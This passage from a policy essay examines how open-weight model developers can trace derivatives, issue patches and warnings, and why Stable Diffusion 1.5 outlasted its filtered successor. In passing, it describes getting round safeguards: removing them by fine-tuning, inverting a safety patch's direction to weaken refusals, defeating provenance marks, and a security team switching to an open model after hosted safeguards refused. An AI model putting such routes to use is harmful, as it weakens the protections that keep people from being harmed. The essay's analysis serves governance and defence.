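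The same thing can happen with a model. A hub might delete a faulty version, and an automated mirror might upload it again the next day because nobody had told the mirror's operator. The solution in the Proximus case, notice in both directions along the supply chain, would suit hubs and hosting companies well. But Proximus knew which directories it supplied, and those directories had their own duties under the GDPR, whereas someone who downloads weights usually has no legal duty to delete them when the developer asks. The GDPR also does not apply to purely personal or household use, so its chain of notices ends at the private individual with a copy at home. There is also little evidence on how many copies of personal data these notices remove.

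### Does the law demand the impossible?

These cases might suggest that the law seldom requires the impossible of people who have lost control of a file. On this view, it instead requires them to stop distributing the file themselves, notify others, and help the people exposed.

| Case | End own distribution | Notify others | Help those exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun files | New Jersey law requires it for unlicensed recipients there | Not required | Not required |
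| WannaCry | Not realistic: the leakers were anonymous | Microsoft did so voluntarily | Microsoft did so voluntarily |
| Research datasets | The creators did so under public pressure | The creators barely did so | The creators offered no remedy |
| Personal data | The GDPR requires it when a person is entitled to erasure | The GDPR requires reasonable steps | The GDPR requires a list of recipients on request |

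These cases support the first half of the idea. None of the rules required anyone to get every copy back, and the GDPR explicitly allows for the limits of technology, cost and effort. A controller must still do what it can within those limits. Proximus could not have removed a phone number from the whole internet, but it still had to contact the directories and Google. Four cases are a small sample, however, and in two of them the law seems to have put no duty on the releaser, perhaps only because legislators had not thought about the problem.

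The second half has less support. Of the rules here, only the GDPR required notice, and none required substantial help for the people exposed. Lawmakers found it easiest to restrict distribution. The most useful help came from Microsoft, which acted voluntarily and had not released the attack tools. A legal duty on AI developers to help likely victims would go further than any of these rules, but Microsoft's response suggests that such help can be more useful than a takedown.

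Legislators can also respond to irreversible releases by regulating the release itself. New Jersey made it a crime to hand over new copies of Defense Distributed's files, but did not set out what the company should do about old ones. Under the GDPR, a company that publishes personal data unlawfully may owe compensation even if it later does everything reasonable to have the copies erased. Losing control of a file limits what the releaser can be made to do afterwards, but it is no defence for the release. AI developers who argue that they can do nothing after release may therefore strengthen the case for stricter rules beforehand.

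For the flaw case, Article 17(2) looks like the best model of the four. It is designed for cases where other people have copies, and it requires only what is feasible. A similar rule for weights would have the developer notify the hubs, the hosting companies and the makers of the derivatives it can identify, each of which would then notify its own users. For IBM's Granite 3.1, notifying the publishers of two fine-tunes could in principle have reached most of the family tree. But if either publisher had not passed the notice on, it might not have reached anyone further down that branch.

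## Can a developer monitor copies and derivatives?

A chain of notices like the one in the Proximus case works only if the developer knows whom to notify. For open weights, that means finding the people who publish derivatives and noticing when a derivative causes trouble. Developers can learn quite a lot about models on public hubs but very little about copies that people run privately. Methods that might reveal more about private copies would mostly expose honest users.

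### Family trees that publishers declare

The easiest way to find derivatives is to search the labels that uploaders give them. Someone who uploads a derivative to Hugging Face can fill in a field that names the base model, and the developer can search that field to list derivatives of its model and the accounts that published them. But the field is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier measurement that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face document no parent. Some of these are presumably original models with no parent to name, so it is unclear how many derivatives lack a label.

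Researchers can recover some of the missing links from other text on a model's page. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, took a snapshot of all 2,142,823 public models on Hugging Face in October 2025. They read the base-model field, searched the model cards for phrases such as "fine-tuned from", and looked for endings in model names that indicate compression. They found 1,033,781 links between parent and child models, which still left more than half of the models with no known parent.

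To check the links, Xu and colleagues compared their results for 417 models with the judgments of another AI model, GPT-5. About 94% of the links they had drawn were right, and they had found about 94% of the links that existed. However, they wrongly assigned a parent to nearly a third of the models that had none. Searching also cannot reveal a parent that the publisher never mentioned.

### How use restrictions fade

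Many developers attach conditions to their weights, such as a ban on using them for surveillance or malware. Xu and colleagues examined how far down the family trees these conditions stay visible. They followed 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with such restrictions, for up to ten steps. A program scored each model's licence text for prohibitions and named harms. They checked its verdicts on 200 licences against labels agreed by a person and an AI model. Of the licences the program flagged, 96% had restrictions, and it flagged 91% of the licences that had them.

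The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps, so most models two steps from the source no longer showed one. Xu and colleagues also measured how often public information was good enough to tell whether a restriction applied. It was good enough for 38% of models one step from the source, more than half at some of the next three steps, and only 9% at the seventh. They call this step the "governance horizon" because fewer than a fifth of the models there could be judged.

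The horizon is the paper's main finding, but the loss at the first step probably matters more. Most derivatives are close to the original, and the information is already inadequate for 62% of derivatives at that step. The labels may not reflect the legal position, since a restriction can still bind someone whose model card omits it. But a safety warning on a model card would probably be lost in much the same way.

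*Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found a similar loss in chains that run from a dataset through a model to an application. Among 87,639 chains with a known licence at every stage, 37.5% lost at least one category of licence terms.

Software seems to preserve licence conditions better. Xu and colleagues looked at Python packages that depend on code with strict sharing conditions. On their scale, the strictness of the licences fell from 1.00 to 0.42 in two steps and then roughly levelled off. They think this is because each package lists its dependencies in a form computers can read. The two measures are different, so the comparison is rough.

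They also simulated rules a hub could adopt. Automatically copying the parent's licence to the child had no effect on the horizon when the rule reached fewer than half of the unlabelled models, because many family trees have no licence information to copy. Requiring every publisher to declare a licence worked better. With 75% enforcement, the horizon averaged about 20 steps, though individual runs varied from 8 to more than 30. People can still ignore a declared licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes better documents and terms but says they also need technical detection and robust enforcement.

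### Inferring a parent from the weights

When the label is missing or false, a developer can often identify the parent model by comparing weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative's weights still closely match its parent's.

Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that uses this. For a model with 7 billion numbers, it reads 100 to 300 MB of the 15 GB file, sampling the same positions in every model of the same shape. It compares four kinds of pattern in the sample with those of 37 well-known base models and returns a verdict, such as "fine-tune", "merge" or "no match", with a probability. This takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection. A compressed copy of the model Mistral 7B scored 0.998 for similarity to its real parent and 0.003 for similarity to an unrelated model of the same shape.

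They tested the tool on 15 models whose publishers had documented the parentage, comparing each with eight possible parents. It identified all 13 true parents and raised no false alarms in the other 107 comparisons. This is encouraging, but the test was small. A tool that missed one parent in five would still identify all 13 about one time in 18. A tool with a 1% false alarm rate would make no errors in 107 comparisons about a third of the time. If a developer used that tool to check all 2.9 million models on the hub against its own, it could produce up to 29,000 false matches.

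*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a different weight test, which also separated descendants from unrelated models perfectly on small benchmarks. The descendants included fine-tuned, compressed and pruned models (pruning deletes some of the weights). On public models based on Llama 2, the test correctly identified three related and seven unrelated ones. Its score is symmetric, so it can show that two models are related but not which came first. It works only on models with compatible structures.

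Both tests treat a distilled model as unrelated. Distillation trains a new model on another model's answers, which passes on behaviour but not weights. The tests are right about ancestry, but they could mislead a developer in the flaw case, because a model trained on a faulty coding model's answers may well write the same insecure code.

False accusations are a serious risk too. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, while unrelated pairs usually scored about 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that it derived its model from Qwen, and the group's analysis disappeared from the web. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore set their tool to abstain when the evidence is weak, so it misses some real descendants.

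Casper and colleagues consider it impractical for now to map the ancestry of every model on a hub, since this would take millions of pairwise comparisons. A developer looking only for descendants of its own models needs fewer comparisons. Hugging Face grew by roughly 2,800 models a day between October 2025 and July 2026. At two minutes per model, about four ordinary computers could compare every new upload with the developer's releases. Larger models would take longer, and people who deliberately disguise a model's origin can defeat some of these tests.

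### Testing outputs when the weights are hidden

A company may build a chatbot on somebody else's open model and let customers see only the answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test for such cases. The tester sends the same short random prompts to the suspect model, to the possible parent and to a set of unrelated "control" models. For each prompt, it compares only the first token (a word or piece of a word) of each answer. The similarity of two models is

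μ = (number of prompts with the same first token) / (number of prompts).

The tester reports descent only if the suspect is significantly more similar to the possible parent than to any of the controls. For example, if a chatbot matched the released model on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts and the closest control on 1,100, the tester would report descent, because chance would almost never produce such a gap.

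On two collections totaling more than 600 models, 90–95% of the matches the tester reported were correct, and it found 80–90% of the real descendants. On the collection of smaller models, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of descendants found from 56% to 77% but lowered the share of reported matches that were correct from 95% to 92%. With more prompts, the tester also picks up weaker similarities, which can exist because two developers trained on similar text.

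The test's accuracy depends on the choice of controls. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four random controls for the collection of smaller models, fewer than 10% of the reported matches were correct. A coding model needs other coding models as controls, or ordinary similarities between coding models will look like evidence that one was derived from another. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test. Their largest models had 4 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as gpt-oss-120b, so it is unclear whether the test would be as accurate on the models that developers most need to trace.

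Later work gives more informative answers. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that picks out a set of likely ancestors from a list of candidates and guarantees, at a chosen confidence level, that the set includes every true ancestor on the list. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) rebuilds whole family trees, including which model descends from which, and tests its method on 25 trees. The method relies on a child model inheriting some of its parent's unusually good fit to the parent's training examples. However, it needs the probabilities that a model assigns to a given text, which many commercial services do not reveal.

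### Marks placed before release

A developer can also put an identifying mark in the model before release. Some marks are added by the software that generates text, which subtly favours certain words, but a user can avoid them by running the model with other software. Others are in the weights, either as a faint pattern in the numbers or as an odd response to a secret prompt. The developer can later check a suspect model for the pattern or send it the prompt.

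Researchers have no standard test of how well these marks survive realistic combinations of changes, so it is hard to give one accuracy figure for them. Casper and colleagues cite an evaluation showing that marks meant to identify a model's text can become undetectable after the model is compressed, fine-tuned, merged or pruned. Honest users routinely make these changes, so a mark may disappear without anyone trying to remove it. Marks in the weights can be sturdier, but Casper and colleagues warn that distillation and combined attacks still defeat them. A developer that did not mark its model before release cannot mark the copies people already have.

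Few developers seem to be trying to monitor copies of their models. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded models of 2025, each from a different organisation, and found no mention of any method for tracing copies. Some of these developers may use such methods without saying so.

### Watching for trouble in public

None of these tests shows whether anybody is using a model to do harm. To learn that, a developer mostly depends on what other people notice and report. It can read bug reports, search forums for its model's name, and follow security companies' reports on malware. Casper and colleagues mention that researchers identified versions of open models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. Nikolić and colleagues cite a report that Llama 3.1 had been used for military operations in violation of its licence.

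Nobody has measured how accurate this kind of monitoring is, because the amount of unreported misuse is unknown. It also relies heavily on luck. Bin Adil and Aamir describe how outsiders showed in June 2024 that a project called Llama3-V had largely copied another team's model, but that discovery depended on somebody with the right skills happening to spend time on it.

Even the number of public models with their safeguards removed is uncertain. Casper and colleagues put it in the thousands for text models but give no date or sampling method. A developer could count the derivatives whose names or descriptions advertise the removal. That count would miss models that don't advertise it, would include some where the removal failed, and might count one model several times if people had uploaded compressed versions. Download counts would be a better measure of the danger than the number of models,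 but they would not show who was downloading them or why.

Scans for exposed servers can reach a little further. Some people run a model on their own machine and accidentally leave it open to the internet. A scanner sends a standard request to many internet addresses, and the machines that answer may list their installed models. But an operator can rename a model, and a machine behind a firewall won't answer. The scan also doesn't show how anyone uses the model, so it is better at finding careless owners than dangerous ones. In the flaw case, the addresses could still be useful if a hosting company agreed to pass on a warning.

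A developer that also runs a hosted version of its model can look for misuse there and assume that some of the same misuse happens with downloaded copies. Tse and colleagues recommend this kind of indirect evidence, along with checks of publicly hosted derivatives and shared warning systems, but accept that a gap in monitoring remains. If criminals keep trying to use the hosted service to write fraudulent emails, the developer learns something about demand but much less about how often they succeed with a downloaded copy that has no safeguards. People who plan serious crimes also have good reason to avoid the hosted version, so its logs may miss the worst cases.

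### What stays out of sight

| Where the model runs | What the developer can find out |
|---|---|
| Public hub | Probable ancestry, number of downloads and the publisher's account |
| Another company's online service | Probable ancestry, from the answers |
| Server left open to the internet | Perhaps the model's name |
| Company's internal network | Only what the company chooses to report |
| Offline computer | Nothing, unless the user or a victim reports a problem |

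The last two rows may account for a large part of actual use, though nobody can say how large. The most thorough official account of the problem is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It drew on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants in total. It records what experts find difficult and does not test any method. One participant said that open-weight models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

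Rao and colleagues also show that monitoring is weak for AI systems in general. Companies often do not know which AI tools their staff use on personal devices, and developers of hosted models may not know how their customers' products use those models. Participants said it was unclear where to report bad model behaviour, that companies had little incentive to report incidents, and that incident tracking depended too much on the news. They also said that many organisations do not check for violations of their terms of use, even though people can fine-tune models to produce child sexual abuse material. Developers could therefore detect some of the violations they now miss if they checked for them.

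### The privacy cost of better tracing

A developer could monitor more if it were willing to use more intrusive methods. It could require everyone to register before downloading and give each person a copy with a different hidden mark, so that a copy found later could be traced to the person who first received it. It could release the model only with software that reports back on how people use it. Some proposals involve hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) favours controls on the chips that run models, but says these controls would need independent audits, public logs of every action and expiry dates to stop governments from using them for censorship or repression.

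These measures would take away much of the privacy that draws hospitals and others to open weights. Removing names from the reports might not restore that privacy. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and details of an AI agent's activities could help an outsider identify the user.

Tracing would also mainly burden honest users, who would register under their real names and leave the reporting software on, while criminals could avoid both. Stronger tracing would help somewhat when a model has a flaw, because the honest users it identifies are the ones who need a warning, but a voluntary mailing list could reach many of them with far less intrusion. For misuse, tracing would need to be very hard to evade to justify collecting a list of everyone who uses a model.

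### What a monitoring duty could cover

A reasonable duty could therefore stick to public information and to reports that people choose to send. The EU's Code of Practice has its own list of monitoring methods, but a basic version for a widely used model might require the developer to:

- run a public address for reports of faults and misuse, and have somebody read them;
- keep a list of the most downloaded derivatives, with a way to contact each publisher, and use weight tests to find popular ones that lack a label;
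- check a sample of those derivatives when it discovers a serious problem in the original;
- review published security research and any misuse of its own hosted version;
- keep a record of what it checked and what it found.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* found that few downloads go to models more than one step from the original, so the list of derivatives would not have to cover many generations. Missing labels make that finding less certain. Still, a developer that already knew how to reach the publishers of its 100 most popular derivatives would be far better prepared to send a warning than one that started looking after it found a fault. A developer could also compare downloads of different versions to see whether people were still choosing an old one.

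A developer who finds a match with a weight or output test should ask the uploader about it before requesting a takedown, because these tests could easily produce false accusations at scale. Hubs could do some of this work more efficiently than developers. A hub could test each new model once, at upload, and show everyone the probable parent, whereas separate developers would all have to scan the same files. Participants in NIST's workshops disagreed or were unsure about who should be responsible for monitoring. A small research group that releases one model probably can't do much more than answer the emails it receives.

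The duty should not require a developer to find private copies or identify the people who run them. A developer would not breach it by missing a model that a criminal secretly modified on an offline computer. It would be much harder to excuse a developer that ignored a derivative with a million downloads, a public description of its missing safeguards and a link to the original model.

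## What can be repaired or warned about after release?

A developer that finds a serious fault in a released model can publish a repair, a warning or both. The most thorough repair is a new set of weights, trained to behave better. The developer can also publish a much smaller repair, such as an add-on patch, a revised system prompt or chat template, or a guard model. Sometimes a safer default setting in the software that loads the model also helps.

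| Repair | What an honest user has to do | How a hostile user avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected weights | Download the new file, test it and repeat any fine-tuning | Keep the old file |
| Add-on patch | Load a small extra file and test the result | Leave it out |
| System prompt or chat template | Replace some text | Write a different one |
| Guard model | Run a second model next to the first | Switch it off |
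| Safer default setting | Update the loading software | Change the setting back |

Developers cannot force anyone to apply these repairs. The main questions are how well the repairs work and whether they reach the people who want them.

### Patches small enough to email

A new system prompt is the easiest repair. One quickly reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy, but a simple instruction may do much less for other faults. In *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025), telling Llama 3 8B to "generate safe responses" made its output only marginally less toxic.

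One patch works like an instruction but consists of numbers instead of words. A language model converts each token of a request into a list of numbers before processing it. The patch is 50 such lists, which the user's software puts in front of every request. For Llama 2 7B, that is about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size. At two bytes per number, the file would take up about 0.4 MB.

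Making the patch requires a safer model to act as a teacher. The ideal patch *P* would minimise the average, over many prompts *x*, of

KL(π_safe(· | *x*) ‖ π_old(· | *P*, *x*)),

where π stands for a model's probabilities for the next token, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Online services often hide these probabilities, so Arif and colleagues approximated the goal in two stages using only the teacher's written answers. First they trained the patch to make the old model reproduce those answers. Then they showed it pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from each model, and trained it to make the teacher's answer relatively more likely. The old model's own weights stayed the same throughout.

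On Llama 2 7B, the patch reduced a toxicity score by 69%, compared with 73% for a conventional adapter with about 200 times as many parameters. The patch took 1.7 hours to train and added 2.5% overhead when running the model, while the adapter took 2.3 hours and added 24%. In a separate test on harmful requests, patched models resisted attacks about as well as their teacher models did.

Patches for different faults do not combine easily, though. The toxicity patch alone cut the share of test prompts that produced toxic text from 100% to 43%. When Arif and colleagues averaged that patch with one for gender bias, the share returned to 100%. Loading one patch after the other brought it to 83%, even though they had trained the second to work with the first. Training a single patch on both problems was the best compromise, at 58%. A developer that fixes several faults over time would therefore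 do better to issue one cumulative patch each time than separate ones.

An older experiment is closer to the flaw case. *Hotfixing Large Language Models for Code* (2024) describes small adapters that reduced the buggy code written by a family of coding models by up to 50%, without hurting their results on a standard programming test. That is useful, but even the best reported result left half the buggy code. A developer that publishes such a patch should say how much of the problem remains, because users may otherwise stop checking their code.

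### One patch for many derivatives

Many honest users run a derivative, and a patch made for the original may not suit it. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested whether a single patch could work for a whole family of public models. They recorded the original model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts and took the difference between the averages:

*v* = μ_harmful − μ_harmless.

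They then turned this "safety direction" into a small change to the weights that users can load or remove. The change requires no training and needs to be made only once per model family.

Han and Takahashi scored models from 0 to 100 on refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, accepting harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning. Across eight relatives of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, the patch raised the average score for refusing harmful requests from 50.9 to 59.3, above the original's 55.8. The average score for accepting harmless requests fell from 30.0 to 27.9. On average across the four measures, the patch recovered a little over half of what the relatives had lost compared with the original.

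But three of the eight got worse overall, including a coding model. Among derivatives of a much larger, 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the patch improved both safety scores but lowered the score on harmless requests by 7.6 points, and the overall average fell slightly. The similarity between a derivative's weights and the original's poorly predicted whether the patch would help, so a developer can't use the ancestry tests from the previous section to decide which derivatives its patch will suit.

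The scores are also rather noisy. Three AI models judged the answers by majority vote, and they were unanimous only 22% of the time. In some groups of models, the improvement in safety became a decline when Han and Takahashi counted only one judge's verdicts. The experiment is good evidence that a shared patch can help some derivatives, but each derivative's publisher would still have to test the patch on its own model. The developer could make that easier by releasing its test prompts with the patch.

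### Where a patch stops

Suppose the developer in the flaw case publishes corrected weights and a small, separate patch on a hub. Programs that request the model by name will normally get the new weights the next time they download the files, but programs that request an exact version will keep getting the old ones. Neither kind of program will load the patch unless somebody changes its code.

Other people often make and upload compressed copies of a model. Arif and colleagues trained some of their patches directly on compressed models, so compression doesn't rule out this kind of repair. But they did not test whether a patch made for an original also works on its compressed copies. To update a copy with the corrected weights, its maker has to repeat the compression. For gpt-oss-120b, the user who converted LM Studio's compressed version would have to wait for LM Studio to update it or start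 again from OpenAI's corrected weights.

Fine-tuned derivatives can keep a flaw for a long time. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged, for example because opening the file could run malicious code. One of them, a popular text classifier, had 24 derivatives, of which only four had switched to a safer file format. These flaws are in the files, not the models' behaviour, but developers of derivatives would also have to adopt any behavioural fix, which would usually be harder to apply than a change of format.

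Hosting companies are probably in the best position to install a patch, because when one updates the model on its servers, all its customers get the repair without doing anything. However, a company may hesitate if the patch slows the service or changes answers that customers rely on. A customer who reaches the model through OpenRouter might therefore get a patched version from one host and an unpatched one from another.

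Application developers seem to change their models less readily than their other components. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) examined 323 open-source projects that use downloadable models. It compared 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases and found that models changed in 406, or 14%. Ordinary software libraries changed about three times as often. The projects also tended to add models without removing old ones. The count would probably miss an application that received new weights under the same name, so it doesn't show how often repairs of that kind reach applications. But it suggests that few developers routinely review which models their software uses.

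People who run the model on private machines will get the patch only if they look for it or have asked to be told about updates. Safer defaults in the software that loads the model can help some of these users. Nguyen and colleagues found that programmers often relied on the loading software's defaults, and that some explicitly allowed it to run code supplied with the model. If the software refused unsafe files by default, it would protect people who had never read a warning, once they installed the update. But such a setting would not make a faulty coding model write secure code. The software could apply the developer's patch automatically, but this might change how a product behaves without its maker's knowledge.

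### Warnings that stay on one page

A notice on the model card is easy to publish, but users can easily miss it. Nguyen and colleagues found that 22% of the flagged models still appeared in public code on GitHub, in more than 5,000 projects. They also found flagged models in 1,239 applications hosted on Hugging Face. They looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 of the Python files and found no sign that programs checked where a model came from or made its files safe before loading them.

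The study concludes that warnings stay attached to the original model while its use spreads elsewhere. That seems right, but the study does not show that people saw the warnings and ignored them. Some of the code may have been written before the warning, and the most frequently mentioned model was one that programmers use for automated tests. The better reading is that a public warning alone does not lead people to update old code.

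A warning would reach more people if software could read it. Security researchers give publicly known software vulnerabilities a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number, and companies use these numbers to check their products for vulnerable components. *TAIBOM* (2025), which describes a system for tracking the components of AI products, notes that model cards contain no CVE information. A separate AI Vulnerability Database gives each entry its own identifier, but *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted only 40 public entries for 2022 and 2023 combined.

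In the flaw case, an identifier would let the publisher of a derivative state that the model has the insecure-code problem, or that a patch has fixed it, whatever the derivative is called. A company could then search its products for the identifier, but only if somebody has recorded which original model each product uses. The missing parent labels on Hugging Face would therefore limit these searches. The security advisory should list the affected versions with their digital fingerprints, describe the faulty code, and include prompts that reproduce the problem. Someone running an unlabelled derivative could use those prompts to test for the fault without knowing which model it came from.

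### One report for several developers

Outsiders often find a fault first, and it may affect more than one developer's models. For example, some prompts that defeat one model's safeguards also work on others. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers who discover such shared flaws often don't know where to report them. Longpre and other colleagues had already argued in 2025 that reporting was neither streamlined nor compatible across organisations.

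The 2026 paper compares 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security agencies and incident databases. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and only two included a question about whether the reporter had made the flaw public or was about to. Eight had some way to coordinate with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. If a researcher told only one company, the others could easily remain exposed.

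Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, intended as a common form for reporting AI flaws, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The form has six required fields. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, since sending evidence of that could be illegal. The form then produces a machine-readable report that the reporter can send to several developers, agencies and databases at once.

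This could save reporters a lot of work, but no one has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. It also does not solve the problem of derivatives, because even if a form automatically notifies the original developer, that developer must still find everyone who built on its model. Longpre and colleagues list flaws that spread through fine-tuning as a subject for future development.

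Subscriptions might fill part of this gap. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes disclosure centres that route reports by tag, so that Meta, for instance, could subscribe to every report about Llama 3.3. A hospital or a small software company could subscribe to the same tag and hear about problems without registering with Meta or revealing how it used the model. This would avoid much of the loss of privacy that tracing involves. People who don't know which model their software uses would still miss the warnings.

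### Who should hear first?

A warning to honest users can also help attackers. In the flaw case, if the developer announces that a popular model often makes a particular mistake in login pages, criminals will know what to look for in other people's programs. The developer could first tell the hosting companies, the publishers of the largest derivatives and the makers of widely used applications, and give them a short time to prepare. But it can't keep the problem private for long, because it doesn't know who most of the users are and can reach them only through a public notice.

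Developers should publish the notice with the fix, because attackers can study a fix to discover the problem it corrects, and AI has made this much cheaper. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. Corrected weights are harder to read than corrected program code, but an attacker could give the old and new coding models the same tasks and compare the results.

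Warnings about misuse should go to different recipients. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, based on a 2024 workshop, distinguishes reckless use, which comes from poor information or judgement, from deliberate misuse. Better documentation and product-safety rules can reduce reckless use. Misuse may also require investment in public safety, because the person causing the harm already knows what the model can do and wants to use it that way.

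Han and Takahashi warn that someone could misuse a safety patch by reversing the sign of its safety direction to weaken a model's refusals. They recommend reviewing patches for misuse and then releasing them in stages. But withholding a patch offers limited protection, because they calculate the direction from the original model, and anyone with the weights and some skill could do the same. A delay mainly stops people who would have needed the finished file. The developer has to weigh this benefit against leaving honest users of weakened derivatives without the patch.

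If the model can attack a program, the developer should first warn the program's maintainers, as the NSA reportedly warned Microsoft before WannaCry. The warning should include enough detail to reproduce the attack. The developer could tell public cybersecurity agencies at the same time, especially if hospitals or power companies use the program. Hosting companies can look for similar requests on their own servers without having a working attack. Once a fix is available, the public notice can tell people to install it without explaining how to get the model to carry out the attack. If criminals are already using the method, waiting protects fewer people, so the developer should warn likely victims sooner, even if the fix is not ready.

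Defenders also have limited time to act on warnings. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a surge of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 and cites a report that security responders were under strain. Lambert sees this as a sign of the system working and expects, somewhat nervously, that the industry will get through a difficult period. A notice that a model has "advanced cyber capabilities" would give a busy maintainer nothing to act on. A warning that named the affected software, the version and the evidence would be far more useful.

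Measures against attackers can also hinder defenders. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison quotes a team that tried to analyse an attack with hosted models. The models' safeguards blocked the team's requests because they contained real attack commands, so the team ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. A developer that asked every host to refuse all questions about attacks might therefore slow down the people it most needed to help. The developer would do better to ask hosts to look for a specific pattern of misuse, and to leave guard models optional for security teams.

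For some kinds of misuse, there is no software maintainer to warn. If criminals use the model to write convincing messages that appear to come from a victim's bank, the developer could give examples to banks, email providers and the police, who can look for the same wording and warn customers. The public warning needs to explain how to recognise the fraud, but it can leave out the model's name, which customers don't need to know.

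## Do safer new releases draw users away from older ones?

A developer can release a safer model and hope that people switch to it. The best-documented failure of this approach is Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image generators. A version with stronger safeguards came out in November 2022, but the older version was still extremely popular almost two years later.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 outlasts its filtered successor

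Stability AI, a London startup, launched Stable Diffusion in August 2022. The New York company Runway released version 1.5 that October, after Stability AI had paid for the computing power to train it. Meyer (2022) reported in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* that Stability AI had released version 2.0 barely three months after the original launch.

For Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stability AI removed sexually explicit images from the training data. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, argued that an open model should not learn from both explicit images and pictures of children, because of the risk of child abuse material. According to The Decoder, some users accused the company of censorship. Stability AI then loosened the filter for version 2.1, probably in part because of these complaints. The filter scored each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be explicit,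 and the model card, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, shows that the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.98 for the last stage of training. A developer whose old model is still available has to compete with it, and may do so by weakening the new model's safeguards.

The older version then turned out to have a worse problem. On December 20, 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, an index of billions of web images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, compared the data with digital fingerprints of known abuse images and used classifiers to look for others. Thiel found 3,226 suspected images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media. LAION, the nonprofit behind the index, took it down.

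Thiel called version 1.5 the most popular model for generating explicit images and blamed this partly on users' dissatisfaction with the more filtered versions. Courthouse News quoted the report as recommending that models based on 1.5 that lack safety measures be "deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible".

Eight months later, version 1.5 was still on its original Hugging Face page. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reported that people and programs had downloaded it from there more than 6 million times in the previous month. This made it the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, 21 months after version 2.0 came out.

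Runway removed the page on August 29, 2024, days after an AI researcher asked why the model was still available. The company called this a "planned deprecation" of models it had not actively maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. That explanation gave users no safety reason to switch.

Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained easy to find after the Runway page was taken down. The model hub Civitai still offered the model and hundreds of its derivatives. On Hugging Face, flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes its copy as a mirror of the "now deprecated" Runway page, and ZXC172's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* is an archive with a note that the model is several generations out of date. Replicate, a hosting company, has offered to run the model for about five cents per run. When forum user aki0327 got an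 error downloading the Runway version, somebody recommended another page with the same content rather than a newer model.

Stability AI's own pages for versions 2.0 and 2.1 also disappeared later, for unclear reasons. In a forum post titled *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, one user asked for that version back because newer ones looked too "polished". So the filtered version had loyal users too, and they also had to rely on unofficial copies.

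### What the Stable Diffusion case can prove

The evidence that users stay with older releases is strongest for people who want to do harm. In a November 2024 case study on the work of Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, Partnership on AI (2024) reported that models based on version 1.5 were still the most popular way to make AI-generated abuse images in dark-web communities. Some offenders had fine-tuned them on real abuse images. The study came out less than three months after Runway's takedown, which was too soon to show much about the takedown's effect. But a filtered version had been available for two years, and the filter gave these users a reason not to switch to it.

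Everyone else's reasons for staying are harder to determine. Some probably disliked the filter, while others had built derivatives on version 1.5 or used software that downloaded it automatically. Runway's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page had about 11,200 likes just before its removal, compared with about 4,000 for Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2-1* in September 2025. But people rarely remove their likes, so the totals don't measure current use.

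Users were also harder to steer because Stability AI made the safer successor, while Runway controlled the page where people found the old version. Stability AI told IEEE Spectrum that it had neither released nor maintained version 1.5. In a discussion on that page titled *Report : Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face representative had said the rights to the model might be disputed. A developer that publishes both versions from its own account would have a better chance of directing people to the new one.

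### Old language models on exposed servers

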